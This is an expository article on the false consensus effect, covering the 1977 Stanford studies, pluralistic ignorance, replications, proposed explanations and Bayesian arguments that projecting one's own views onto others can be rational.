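# The false consensus effect: overestimating how widely one's views are shared

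## What the false consensus effect is and how it was first shown

The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who hold a view or make a choice to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who do not. For example, supporters of a political party tend to estimate its support as higher than its opponents do. Psychologists test for the effect by asking people what they would do and what percentage of others would do the same. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named the effect in *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), which reported four studies of it, all with Stanford undergraduates.

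In the last of the four studies, students had to make a real decision. Eighty undergraduates had volunteered for what they thought was research on communication techniques, and they arrived in groups of two to five. The experimenter asked them to wear a sandwich board, a pair of placards that hang from the shoulders, around campus for about 30 minutes and tally the remarks people made. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for 40 students and "Repent" for the other 40. Anyone who declined would still get credit for taking part. Each student privately ticked a box to say whether they would do it, then estimated how many others would agree.

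Overall, 60% of the students agreed to wear a sign. On average across the two signs, those who agreed estimated that 62.2% would agree, while those who refused estimated that 67.0% would refuse, so each group thought it was the majority. The estimates differed more for "Repent", which 20 of 40 students agreed to wear. Those who agreed estimated that 63.5% would agree, and those who refused estimated 23.3%. For "Eat at Joe's", which 28 of 40 agreed to wear, the estimates were 60.8% and 43.3%.

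Endorsers are people who agree with a statement or make a choice, and non-endorsers are everyone else. A consensus estimate is a person's guess at the percentage of a group that would make the choice. The standard measure of the effect is the estimate gap, which is the endorsers' average estimate minus the non-endorsers'. The gap was about 40 percentage points for "Repent" and 17.5 for "Eat at Joe's". With 40 students, the smaller gap falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (F = 4.0).

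### A relative claim

Many accounts, including the textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect* by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, say simply that people overestimate how many others agree with them. This differs from the 1977 definition, and the "Eat at Joe's" students show why the difference matters.

Of those students, 70% agreed to wear the board. The students who agreed guessed that 60.8% would, about 9 points too low. The students who refused guessed that 43.3% would agree, which put refusal at 56.7% when it was really 30%. Only the students who refused overestimated how many others made the same choice. The results still show the false consensus effect, because the students who agreed estimated agreement 17.5 points higher than those who refused did.

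Ross and colleagues wrote that someone who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few other people would. They claimed only that the tightrope walker sees the choice as less unusual than the rest of us do. The false consensus effect doesn't require people to believe that they are in the majority, a point that *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* also stresses.

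If the two camps' average estimates differ, at least one must be inaccurate, since there is only one true percentage, as Krueger and Clement (1994) point out in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. The gap alone doesn't show which one is wrong. An inaccurate estimate is also not necessarily unreasonable, because people in the two camps start from different evidence, namely their own answers.

### Errors that a whole group shares

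The same 40 students made another mistake, and they made it together. Averaged over both camps, their estimate was that about 56% would agree to wear "Eat at Joe's", 14 points below the actual 70%. A shared error of this kind, in which a group as a whole misjudges what most of its members think or would do, is called pluralistic ignorance. (The 70% is itself a rough figure. Another 40 students could easily have split 60 to 40, and then most of the shared error would disappear.)

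*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) explains that false consensus is a correlation between people's own positions and their estimates, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the group's average estimate and the truth. Neither rules out the other. If every student had lowered their estimate by ten points, the gap between the estimates of students with different positions would be unchanged, but the shared error would be ten points worse.

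Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries for *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*. Respondents underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil, which is an example of pluralistic ignorance. The paper also describes an earlier Australian study in which people greatly overestimated how many Australians thought climate change was not happening. Climate sceptics overestimated it most, so they showed a false consensus effect in addition to the error they shared with everyone else.

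False uniqueness, the opposite of false consensus as commonly defined, means underestimating how many others share one's trait, view or ability. The 28 students who agreed to advertise Joe's are a mild case. But psychologists usually apply the term to people who think they are better than average at something admirable, such as driving or honesty. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, use it for a negative estimate gap, where endorsers give lower estimates than non-endorsers. By that measure the "Eat at Joe's" data contain no false uniqueness, since the gap is positive.

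Galesic and colleagues also showed that the wording of the question can change the sign of the gap. They asked 104 people recruited online about ten characteristics, including whether they had lacked money for food in the past year. When people who had lacked money estimated how many others had too, the gap was negative. When they estimated how many had not, or gave both percentages, it was positive. The proposed explanation is that people search their memory for acquaintances who fit the category in the question, miss some of them, and so underestimate whichever category the question names. Ross and colleagues asked for both percentages and required them to add up to 100, which guards against underestimating only one side. In the 2013 data, that format gave much the same results as the other common format, in which everyone estimates only the percentage of endorsers.

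### The three questionnaire studies

The sandwich board experiment was the last in a series that began with written stories. In Study 1, 320 students each read one of four short stories, 80 to a story, and estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each of two options. They then said what they would do themselves. In one story, a shopper praised a supermarket to a stranger, learned that a hidden crew had filmed the remarks, and was asked to let the chain use them in a television commercial. In another, a class had to vote on whether to write term papers individually or in groups of three with a shared grade. In the third, a driver had been speeding, but the ticket got the details of the incident badly wrong. The fourth was about a referendum on funding for space exploration.

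| Option | Share who chose it | Estimate by those who chose it | Estimate by the others | Estimate gap | Average estimate, all 80 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the film | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 | 69% |
| Write papers individually | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 | 63% |
| Pay the $20 fine by mail | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 | 61% |
| Vote for a cutback in the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 | 43% |

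The last two columns are calculated from the figures that Ross and colleagues published. All four gaps are in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but the gap for the space referendum is much smaller than the others.

The errors the students made as a group follow a different pattern. On the supermarket and space stories, their estimates were within about three points of the truth. They underestimated support for individual papers by 17 points and overestimated the number who would pay the fine by 15, yet the estimate gaps for those two stories are almost the same. In the speeding ticket story, 54% of students said they would go to court, but those students guessed that only 48.3% of their peers would, so they wrongly believed they were in a slight minority. Their answers still contributed to a false consensus effect because the students who would pay gave a much lower estimate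 of how many would go to court.

Study 2 covered a wider range of topics. Eighty students placed themselves in one of two categories on 35 items about their traits, tastes, habits, problems and expectations, and estimated how many "college students in general" belonged in each. The researchers dropped one item, on whether President Nixon would be removed from office, because events had made it obsolete. On 32 of the remaining 34, students in a category gave higher estimates of how common it was than students outside it did. On the other two, about preferring basketball to football and attending religious services, their estimates were lower by a single point.

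That count makes the result look more uniform than it was. Only 17 of the differences were significant at the lenient 10% level, and only 11 at the 1% level. The tests were also not independent, because the same 80 people answered every item. Some gaps were large. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63.3% of students expected it too, while those who did not expect it estimated 34.6%. Supporters of the women's liberation movement put its support at 57.3%, and the others put it at 33.4%. But left-of-centre students and the rest gave almost the same estimate of how many students were left of centre (59.7% and 58.0%), and none of the items on everyday activities, such as playing tennis or giving blood, showed a significant gap. Ross and colleagues thought it was too early to say where the limits of the effect lay.

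People answering a questionnaire do not have to live with their choices, and they may imagine the situation in different ways. Studies 3 and 4 were a matched pair designed to address these objections. In Study 3, 104 students read a description of the sandwich-board request and said what they would do. Those who said they would wear the board estimated that 61.4% of their peers would agree to wear it, while those who said they would refuse estimated 30.4%, a gap of 31 points. In Study 4, where the request was real, the gap was 29 points.

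The close match between the two studies is partly luck. For "Eat at Joe's" the gap fell from 33 points in the hypothetical study to 17.5 in the real one, while for "Repent" it rose from 29 to 40. There were too few students per sign to read much into these changes. But the two studies do show that the effect is not just a by-product of hypothetical questions, as Ross and colleagues also concluded. They suggested several causes, including people's tendency to spend time with others who think like them. On whether the finding holds outside Stanford in the 1970s, FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry on *The “false consensus effect”*, lists one replication, from 2018, as successful.

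### Reading character into other people's choices

The 1977 paper had a second hypothesis, which gets less attention today. It drew on a common idea in research on attribution, the study of how ordinary people explain behaviour, that unusual acts are more informative than common ones. If nearly everyone would pay a parking fine, you learn nothing about a person from seeing them pay one. So people who think their own choice is the common one should infer little about a person's character from it, and much more from the opposite choice.

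To test this, the researchers asked students to rate the typical person who would choose each option. For the supermarket story, students rated shyness, cooperativeness, trust and adventurousness; each of the other stories had its own four traits. Each scale ran from 50 points below average to 50 above, and the midpoint meant the rater had no reason to think the person differed from anyone else. The researchers ignored the direction of each rating and added up the distances from the midpoint. A high total meant the rater had drawn strong conclusions about someone from one decision.

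The term-paper story gave the clearest result. Students who preferred group papers scored 100.9 when they rated someone who would choose to work alone, but only 46.8 when they rated someone who would choose a group. Students who preferred to work alone drew nearly equally strong conclusions about both kinds of person (66.4 and 66.6). Like the claim about consensus, this claim is about the difference between the two sets of students. It holds even though only the students who preferred group papers drew much stronger conclusions about one kind of person than the other.

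In Study 4 the students rated two people whom they believed to be earlier participants, one who had agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. They also saw a sheet of likes and dislikes that each person had supposedly filled in. The researchers had invented both sheets and swapped them between the agreeing and the refusing person so that the content could not explain the result. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed (139.7, now summed over eight traits) than about the fellow refuser (106.8). Students who had agreed rated the two about equally (120.1 for the person who agreed and 125.3 for the one who refused). The pattern in Study 3, which was done on paper, was similar and somewhat stronger.

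The support for this hypothesis is weaker than for the first. In Study 1 the effect was clearly significant for two of the four stories, marginal for the speeding ticket and not significant for the space referendum. (Zubrod and colleagues count three stories as significant, one more than the results clearly support.) The researchers also checked whether students' own choices affected their trait ratings beyond the influence of their consensus estimates. When they statistically controlled for those estimates, the effect remained in the supermarket and term-paper stories but disappeared in the other two stories and in both sandwich-board studies. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the effect on judgments of character comes from misjudging the consensus, but it leaves little evidence for a separate tendency to infer more about character from choices unlike one's own.

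Psychologists had argued that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by personality. Ross and colleagues suggested that false consensus might account for part of that difference. Everyone acts differently from us in some situations, and if we underestimate how common those actions are, other people will seem to have many peculiar traits. The researchers added that their results did not prove false consensus was the only cause.

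### An earlier finding about cheating

Katz and Allport had reported the basic pattern almost half a century earlier in *Students' Attitudes* (1931), which analysed a long questionnaire about college life that Syracuse University students completed in 1926. According to Rice, in *Review of Students' Attitudes by Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport*, 3,510 students answered anonymously on subjects such as religion, sex, fraternities and cheating in exams, or "cribbing". The more a student admitted to cheating, the more cheating that student expected of others. Krueger and Clement open their paper with this result, and Ross and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their own.

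Katz and Allport thought this happened because people bolster an attitude by believing that most of their group shares it, which is easiest when nobody knows what the others really think. They called this situation "pluralistic ignorance", so the name for the shared error appeared in the same book as an early case of false consensus.

Their fraternity data show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a classic shared error in which most white members privately had no objection to admitting racial minorities but voted to exclude them because they thought they were alone in this view. However, the book's own summary chapter reports that no more than 5% were willing to admit Black people to "intimate social relationships". Although many members blamed the group's opinion for the exclusions, Katz and Allport suspected that some were projecting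 their own prejudice onto the group. On that reading, the members were right about what their fraternity brothers thought but mistaken, or less than candid, about their own views.

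## How large the effect is and what produces it

In 1985 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests of the false consensus effect from 23 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, describe the average effect in that meta-analysis as moderate, with a correlation of .31 between people's own positions and their estimates of other people's positions.

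According to Zubrod and colleagues, the effect tended to be larger when participants had only a few choices to judge, and when they estimated other people's choices before stating their own. In a later meta-analysis, *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, Robbins and Krueger (2005) found that people project more onto groups they belong to than onto groups they don't.

The 1985 average may be too high because it came from published studies, and researchers who found no effect may have tended not to publish their results. Meta-analysts at the time could estimate how many unpublished null results would cancel a finding, but methods for correcting the average itself came into wide use only later.

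### A replication with thousands of participants

Many Labs 2 avoided this problem by having its protocols reviewed before data collection and reporting every result. It repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Two of the findings came from stories in the first 1977 study: the shopper whom a supermarket wants to put in a commercial, and the driver with the inaccurate speeding ticket.

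| Story | Study | People | Estimate by those who would sign or pay | Estimate by the others | Estimate gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 1977 | 80 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 | 0.99 |
| Supermarket | Many Labs 2 | 7,205 | 69.2% | 43.4% | 25.8 | 1.18 |
| Speeding ticket | 1977 | 80 | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 | 0.80 |
| Speeding ticket | Many Labs 2 | 7,827 | 72.5% | 48.8% | 23.7 | 0.95 |

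Cohen's d is the gap between the two camps' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within each camp. Both effects were larger than the originals, which was true of only seven of the 28 findings. The median d across all 28 fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

The results also varied little from place to place. The supermarket story produced a statistically significant effect in every sample, and the differences between samples were no bigger than expected by chance. The speeding ticket produced a significant effect in 93% of samples. The size of that effect varied somewhat more than expected by chance, but Klein and colleagues could not trace the variation to culture or to whether people took part online.

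A correlation of .31 corresponds to a d of about 0.65 if the two groups are equally large. With the spread of answers in Many Labs 2, that would be a gap of roughly 15 percentage points, well below the gap for either story. The stories may be especially likely to produce the effect. In the 1977 version, each student read only one story and estimated other people's choices before giving their own, and the meta-analysis linked both conditions to larger effects.

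Many Labs 2 covered only imagined choices. FORRT's atlas, which may be incomplete, lists no direct replication of the sandwich-board experiment, in which students had to make a real choice. Other research has covered real behaviour, including what people buy and what they guess when money is at stake.

### Minorities and majorities

The psychologist Brett Pelham, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that false consensus is much stronger among people who hold minority views. In one sample, 30% of college students believed that technologically advanced aliens exist, and those students thought about 60% of their peers agreed.

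This uses the looser meaning of the term, which compares people's estimates with the truth. Each item has only one estimate gap between the two camps, so the gap cannot be larger for one camp than for the other. The pattern is also likely because people tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones on any subject, as Geiger and colleagues note, and a minority's share is the smaller one. Someone who guessed 50% for everything would appear to show false consensus on every minority view they held.

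### A biased sample of acquaintances

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that people know others like themselves. A vegetarian probably has more vegetarian friends than a butcher, so if both judge the country by their friends, the vegetarian will give a higher estimate of how many people are vegetarian. If so, the gap between the two groups' estimates should depend on the make-up of their social circles.

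Galesic and colleagues tested whether people's social circles could explain the effect, using their online survey of ten characteristics. People estimated the percentage with each characteristic in the whole United States and among adults they had met face to face at least twice that year. The gap between the two camps' estimates for their social circles closely tracked the gap between their national estimates (r = .89 across nine ways of asking the question and calculating the gap). This fits the explanation well, but the same people supplied both estimates, so the correlation could also arise if they project their views onto both their friends and the country.

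The researchers turned the idea into a small model that also accounts for the influence of question wording. Suppose a percentage *c* of a person's circle endorses a view, and the person recalls a fraction *a* of the acquaintances who fit a question.

- If the question is about endorsers, the answer is *a* × *c*.
- If it is about non-endorsers, the answer is *a* × (100 − *c*), which implies that the remaining 100 − *a* × (100 − *c*) per cent are endorsers.
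- If it asks for both and requires a total of 100, the forgetting cancels out and the answer is *c*.

If 20% of a person's circle are endorsers and the person recalls 80% of the relevant acquaintances, the three formats put the share of endorsers at 16%, 36% and 20%. When researchers ask each camp only about its own side, endorsers' estimate of that share is 20 points lower than the other camp's, even if both camps have identical circles. When researchers ask everyone about endorsers, identical circles produce no gap, but endorsers' estimate is 16 points higher if their circles contain 20 percentage points more endorsers than the other camp's.

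In the usual formats, the model produces the effect only if people have different social circles. But people generally think that people like themselves make up a smaller share of the country than of their own circle, which suggests that they make some allowance for having unusual friends. The model leaves this out. Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, argue that the allowance is too small because people treat similar friends as if each were an independent draw from the population.

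A 2021 experiment by Luzsa and Mayr, described by Zubrod and colleagues, provides better evidence of cause. People who saw news feeds that agreed with them overestimated public support for their views, especially when the feeds showed "likes". Those with a strong interest in the topic were more sceptical of such cues. Outside the laboratory, Bunker and Varnum found that heavier users of social media showed stronger false consensus effects, but the difference was smaller than laypeople expected.

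### How easily one's own choice comes to mind

A second explanation is that people judge how common a position is by how readily it comes to mind. They have usually thought most about their own position, so it seems common to them. The reference site Simply Psychology describes a related prediction that concentrating on a single position should make it seem more widespread, while considering several should weaken that impression.

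The evidence on question order doesn't fit this account well. Stating your choice should bring it to mind, so the gap should be larger when people give their own answer first. The 1985 meta-analysis suggests the opposite. People may have already made up their minds by the time they estimate, so that question order matters little, but that would make the account difficult to test.

Extreme people may be more memorable than average ones, which would lead everybody to exaggerate how extreme the population is. To test this, Proto and Sgroi asked 154 students at the University of Warwick to estimate the average height of the tallest and shortest tenth of students, and to do the same for weight, happiness and politics. The students exaggerated the extremes only for right-wing views. This makes it unlikely that memorable extremes caused the false consensus the researchers observed, but it doesn't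 settle whether people's own choices come to mind too easily.

### Different readings of the question

People who answer the same question may imagine different situations. Asked to wear a sign that says "Repent", one student pictures a half-hour joke, agrees, and expects others to agree, while another pictures meeting a professor, refuses, and expects others to refuse. Each may be estimating sensibly how people would respond to the situation they imagine, but they wrongly assume that everyone imagines the same one.

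If this explanation is right, vague questions should produce a larger effect than precise ones. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that the effect did tend to be larger on items that left more room for interpretation. A second study in the same paper reproduced the result experimentally.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also turns up where there is little to interpret. Proto and Sgroi found it for height and weight, even though their students could see one another every day and judged only students of their own gender. Tall students thought the student body was taller than short students did. (Some of the evidence is less direct. The researchers also asked students what percentage of others were shorter than they were, and anyone unsure of the answer may drift towards 50%, which makes tall and short people alike seem to think they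 are more typical than they are.)

### The wish to seem normal

Believing that others agree with you is comforting, and saying that they do may make you look less odd. If people inflate their estimates for these reasons, rewarding accuracy should make them more careful.

Mullen tested this with *Play the Percentages*, an old American television game show in which contestants guessed what percentage of the studio audience could answer a trivia question. For example, 72% of one audience knew that Hubert Humphrey had represented Minnesota in Congress. Contestants could win thousands of dollars in cash and prizes for good guesses. Even so, according to SPSP, contestants who knew an answer consistently overestimated how many in the audience knew it, and the error was largest on the hard questions.

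The prizes make it unlikely that contestants were adjusting their guesses to look good. But once you know that Humphrey came from Minnesota, it is hard to imagine not knowing it, and that difficulty might inflate estimates of how many people know a fact without affecting estimates of how many share a political opinion.

Proto and Sgroi's experiment covered more topics and offered smaller rewards. Students could earn a £5 bonus if a randomly chosen answer was within 10% of the truth. The effect appeared for height, weight, happiness, political views and brand of mobile phone. It also appeared for a hypothetical choice between trusting one's own information about a restaurant and deferring to a colleague's.

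Another test is whether the effect is stronger when people state their own choice before estimating how common it is, since someone who has just admitted to an unusual choice has more reason to claim that it is common. According to Zubrod and colleagues, the 1985 meta-analysis found no evidence that question order made this difference.

These results are evidence against deliberate face-saving, but weaker evidence against a sincere wish to be like other people, which money might not remove. Pelham describes research by Mauricio Carvallo and colleagues in which the need to belong made people somewhat more prone to false consensus. The effect also appears for undesirable traits and personal problems. Simply Psychology's overview treats this as evidence against motivational explanations, but the argument seems weak because a person with an embarrassing problem has an obvious reason to hope that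 it is common.

The four explanations are compatible, and a 1987 review by Marks and Miller concluded that no single one covers every case. The explanations based on friends and ambiguous questions have the most direct support in these studies. Some of the gap may also need no special explanation, because a person's own answer is evidence about other people's answers.

### Abilities and good conduct

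The usual explanation of false uniqueness about admirable qualities is also motivational. People enjoy standing out in their talents, even though they like having company in their opinions. Suls and Wan proposed this in 1987, but Galesic and colleagues note that support was inconsistent when the pair and a colleague studied health-protective behaviour the following year. The game-show contestants don't fit the explanation well either, because those who knew the answer to a hard question overestimated how many others knew it, even though knowing it is something to be proud of.

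In 2003, Moore and Kim proposed that people know more about themselves than about others and rely too heavily on that knowledge, which can produce errors resembling either false consensus or false uniqueness. But they compared estimates with the actual figures, so their results do not show that people who hold a view give lower estimates of its popularity than people who don't.

The same caution applies to a survey of 367 American adults about childhood vaccination, summarised by Simply Psychology. Conservatives overestimated how many like-minded people agreed with them, while liberals underestimated it. Each side could still have given a higher estimate for its own view than the other side gave it.

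### Opinions about climate change

The Australian results mentioned earlier come from Leviston, Walker and Morwinski (2013), *Your opinion on climate change might not be as common*. They surveyed about 5,000 people twice, a year apart, and found both a false consensus effect and a shared overestimate of how common climate scepticism was. People with the strongest false consensus were less likely to change their opinions between the surveys.

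The size of the overestimate is harder to determine. The blog Scepticwatch, in *field of battle* (2011), quotes a summary of Australian research, apparently the same work, in which people guessed that deniers made up a quarter of the population when the true figure was under 7%. This account is second-hand, so the figures are only a rough guide.

In an Indiana survey, people who doubted climate change was happening estimated that only about 43% of the state's residents believed it was, so they thought they were in the majority (Route Fifty, *How Many Americans Believe in Climate Change?*, 2019). Respondents as a whole also underestimated belief in climate change, by about 24%.

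In the 11-country survey by Geiger and colleagues, people in every country overestimated the share of their compatriots who think the climate is not changing. The actual shares were between 2% and 5%, and the overestimates ranged from 6.2 percentage points in China to 11.1 in Mexico. In every country except Indonesia, people who accepted human-caused climate change underestimated how many others did too, by as much as 14.5 points in Brazil. Brazilians overall underestimated that share by 20.8 points, so those who did not accept it presumably made larger errors. But the sample had too few sceptics (about 427, including only 15 in China) for the researchers to test whether sceptics made larger errors.

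The largest of these datasets covers 129,902 people in 125 countries. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) used it in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* to test whether AI models could predict people's beliefs about one another. Worldwide, 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people believed that only 43% were. The average underestimate across countries was 28.7 percentage points. In countries where more people were willing, people also gave higher estimates of others' willingness. Powdthavee and Geiger treat this as a sign of projection, but it could equally mean that people have some idea of how willing others in their country are. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the estimates of willing and unwilling people within each country.

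### Averaging biased guesses

When errors do not all point the same way, a crowd can be accurate even though its members are biased. Nelson (2014), in *You know what's on our shopping list*, describes a survey that he ran with Minah Jung. They asked 397 people whether they had bought each of 18 common products on their last trip to the supermarket, and what percentage of the other respondents had. (Half the participants answered about their next trip instead, with much the same results.)

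Buyers gave a higher estimate than non-buyers for all 18 products. The difference could be large. For laundry detergent, buyers thought 69% of the others had bought it, non-buyers thought 29% had, and the true figure was 42%. Whether someone bought detergent is fairly unambiguous, and people face little social pressure to claim that everyone buys it.

Yet when the researchers averaged the estimates of buyers and non-buyers together, the averages correlated .95 with the actual percentages across the 18 products. For detergent, the combined estimate is about 46%, only four points too high, because the buyers' overestimates and the non-buyers' underestimates largely cancelled out. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate averages, since they could all be too high by the same amount. Averaging also cannot remove an error that both groups share, such as the 28.7-point underestimate of other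 people's willingness to pay for climate action.

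## When judging others by yourself is sound reasoning

In 1989 and 1990 the psychologist Robyn Dawes challenged the word "false" in the effect's name. He argued that people who hold a view and people who don't should give different estimates of how common it is, because even one answer, their own, is evidence about a group they know little about.

Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, compares judging others by yourself to drawing chips from a bag. Two people know that the bag holds red and blue chips but have no idea of the proportions. One draws a blue chip and the other a red one. If they then gave the same estimate of the share of blue chips, they would be treating a single draw as uninformative. By the same reasoning, the second draw would be uninformative, and so would every later one, so even a sample of 100,000 chips would be no help in estimating the proportions.

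An obvious objection is that people don't pick themselves at random. Dawes replied by asking why your own choice should be a worse guide to what Stanford students would do than the choice of whoever took part before you. If learning that student's choice would change your estimate, knowing your own should too.

### How large the gap should be

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the size of the change. Krueger and Clement work through the simplest case, in which every whole percentage of blue chips from 0 to 100 is equally likely at the start, so there are 101 possible urns, each with a probability of about 0.99%. Drawing a blue chip rules out the urn that has none. It raises the probability of the urn with 80% blue chips to 1.58%, because that urn yields blue chips more often than the average urn does. The expected share of blue chips, averaged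 over all the urns using their new probabilities, rises from 50% to 67%. A red chip would have lowered it to 33%.

By this reasoning, endorsers who know nothing else about their group should estimate that two thirds of it agrees with them, and non-endorsers should estimate that one third of it endorses the view. The two estimates should therefore differ by 33 points.

Most people know more than that. A convenient way to describe what someone believes about a proportion beforehand, their prior, is the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which works roughly as if the person had already counted *a* endorsers and *b* non-endorsers. If *p* is the true share of endorsers, this prior gives each value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). Endorsers multiply the weight by *p*, the probability of their own answer, which turns the prior into Beta(*a*+1, *b*). Non-endorsers multiply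 it by 1−*p* and get Beta(*a*, *b*+1). The average of a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is *a*/(*a*+*b*), so:

- endorsers should estimate (*a*+1)/(*a*+*b*+1);
- non-endorsers should estimate *a*/(*a*+*b*+1);
- the gap between them should be 1/(*a*+*b*+1).

A uniform prior, which treats every percentage as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). With a Beta(10, 10) prior, endorsers should estimate 52.4% and non-endorsers 47.6%, a gap of less than 5 points.

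Most of the gaps Ross and colleagues found in 1977 were below 33 points, including all four in Study 1 and the 29-point average in Study 4. The clearest exception is the gap of about 40 points for the real "Repent" sign, but that figure comes from only 40 students and has a standard error of about 7 points, so it isn't reliably above 33.

This doesn't show that the students reasoned well, because a 33-point gap is what would be justified for someone who knew nothing about the group. A gap of 20 points, typical of Study 1, would be right for someone whose earlier knowledge was worth about four observations. Stanford undergraduates lived among their peers and presumably knew more than that about their attitudes to term papers. But few of them can have seen anyone asked to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign, so a vague prior was more reasonable there. Nobody measured the students' priors,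 so we can't tell from the 1977 data whether the gaps were too large. The calculation also assumes that both camps start from the same prior, which may not be true of people with different friends.

### Whether you are a fair draw from the group

Your own answer is good evidence about a group only if you are in effect a random member of it. A wine merchant's taste for Burgundy is a poor guide to what the whole country drinks. In *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, Vanberg states formally that judging others by yourself is rational when people's traits come from a common distribution that none of them knows. In the model, the world is in one of two equally likely states, and each person independently has the trait that matches the state with probability *p*, where *p* is more than a half. Two people then share a trait with probability *p*² + (1−*p*)², which is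 also more than a half.

Even when the condition holds, projection doesn't help everyone. Dawes gives an example with three people and two yes-or-no questions. One person says yes to the first question only, and the other two say yes to the second only. Suppose they all know that one question got one yes and the other got two, but not which is which. Their best policy is to estimate 5/9 for the question they said yes to and 4/9 for the other. The average squared error is then 2/81, compared with 1/36 if they all guess a half. The two people in the majority end up closer to the truth than if they had guessed a half, but the one in the minority ends up further from it.

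Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested how much the choice of group matters. People predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate school peer or their own spouse, and Hoch calculated how much weight they should have given to their own attitudes. Of those predicting consumers, 63% gave their own attitudes too much weight, compared with 16% of those predicting peers and 24% of those predicting spouses. Overall, 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes, partly because they had trouble finding and using other information about the people they were judging.

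Dawes describes a similar result from a study with Matthew Mulford, in which Oregon students guessed how most Berkeley students had answered items from a personality questionnaire. Their guesses were quite accurate when they thought the majority shared their own answer, but not at all accurate when they thought the majority differed from them.

### Measuring excess projection

Krueger and Clement accepted that some projection is justified and asked whether people project too much. They couldn't tell from a single item without knowing people's priors, so they looked at each person's answers and estimates across many items.

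*Self-validity* is the correlation between a person's own answers and the actual percentages. It is positive for most people, since most people are in the majority more often than not. The *truly false consensus effect* is the correlation between a person's own answers and the errors in their estimates (the estimate minus the actual percentage). A positive correlation means that the person overestimates how common the views they hold are, relative to the views they don't.

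In their example, a film-goer likes actors A, B and C and dislikes D. The table shows two sets of estimates this person might give.

| Actor | Share who like the actor | Film-goer's view | Bold estimate | Error | Cautious estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Likes | 80% | +10 | 60% | −10 |
| B | 70% | Likes | 80% | +10 | 60% | −10 |
| C | 30% | Likes | 80% | +50 | 60% | +30 |
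| D | 30% | Dislikes | 20% | −10 | 40% | +10 |

The film-goer's own tastes correlate .58 with the actual figures, a correlation called self-validity. Both sets of estimates follow those tastes perfectly, so they also correlate .58 with the actual figures. But the truly false consensus effect is .66 for the bold estimates, which means the film-goer projects too much, and −.17 for the cautious ones, which means the film-goer projects slightly too little.

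Dawes objected in general to inferring bias from people's errors. If you estimate the average weight of students from a random five, your error will always tend towards the five you happened to pick, even though your method is unbiased. That is true of a raw sample average, but a Bayesian estimate is pulled back towards the prior, and if the prior is right the tendency disappears. In Dawes's example, the three people's errors on the questions they said yes to are −1/9, −1/9 and +2/9, which add up to zero. So a positive correlation between answers and errors, over many items and people, is a fair sign that people rely too much on their own answers. Dawes agreed that giving your own answer more weight than another person's would be a truly false consensus.

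Krueger and Zeiger first applied the measure in 1993, using statements such as "I like to flirt" from a personality inventory. People projected too much onto the general population and onto their own gender, but not onto the other gender.

In the first of their 1994 experiments, Krueger and Clement asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with 40 such statements, and later what percentage of people would agree. Some students read a warning about the bias, some saw the correct percentage after each estimate, some got both and some got neither. The average correlation between students' answers and their estimates was .35, and the truly false consensus effect was .16. Neither the warning nor the feedback significantly reduced the effect. It was lowest, at .12, in the group that got neither and highest, at .22, in the group that got both, although differences of that size could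 easily be chance. Feedback reduced the average error from about 22 points to 19, mainly by making students' estimates less extreme.

Projection was still useful to the students, because what little they got right about which statements were popular came from consulting their own answers. Their estimates correlated only .07 with the actual percentages, and the correlation fell to .01 when the researchers statistically removed the influence of those answers.

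A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that the students projected too much because they treated Brown undergraduates as typical Americans. The actual percentages came from a national sample of adults and varied from statement to statement with a standard deviation of 16 points. For a randomly chosen American who knew how much the percentages varied but not which statements were popular, the right gap is about 10 points. The students' average gap was about 11, so they gave their answers about as much weight as a typical American should have. But the students' self-validity was .18, compared with about .32 for a random American, and answers that unrepresentative justify a gap of only about 6 points.

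Students also didn't adjust for how typical they were. Those whose answers were close to the national pattern projected no more than those whose answers were far from it (r = .003). Vanberg considers the objection that people who keep finding themselves in the minority should learn to stop projecting, and replies that this applies only to situations they meet repeatedly. In the 1994 experiment, students who got feedback kept projecting after seeing up to 40 correct percentages, though each percentage was for a different statement.

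### When people know what others chose

A more direct test is to tell people what others chose and see how much they still rely on themselves. In the second 1994 experiment, 97 students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and then saw the answer of someone whom a computer had supposedly picked at random from earlier participants. If both people are random draws from the group, their answers deserve equal weight. In the final estimates, a student's own answer made a difference of 21.2 points, and the other person's made a difference of 9.5. Yet students expected the other person to project nearly as much as they did themselves.

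Some of that imbalance might be reasonable. People who take criticism badly may have friends who do too, so their own answer comes with evidence about other people that the stranger's answer doesn't.

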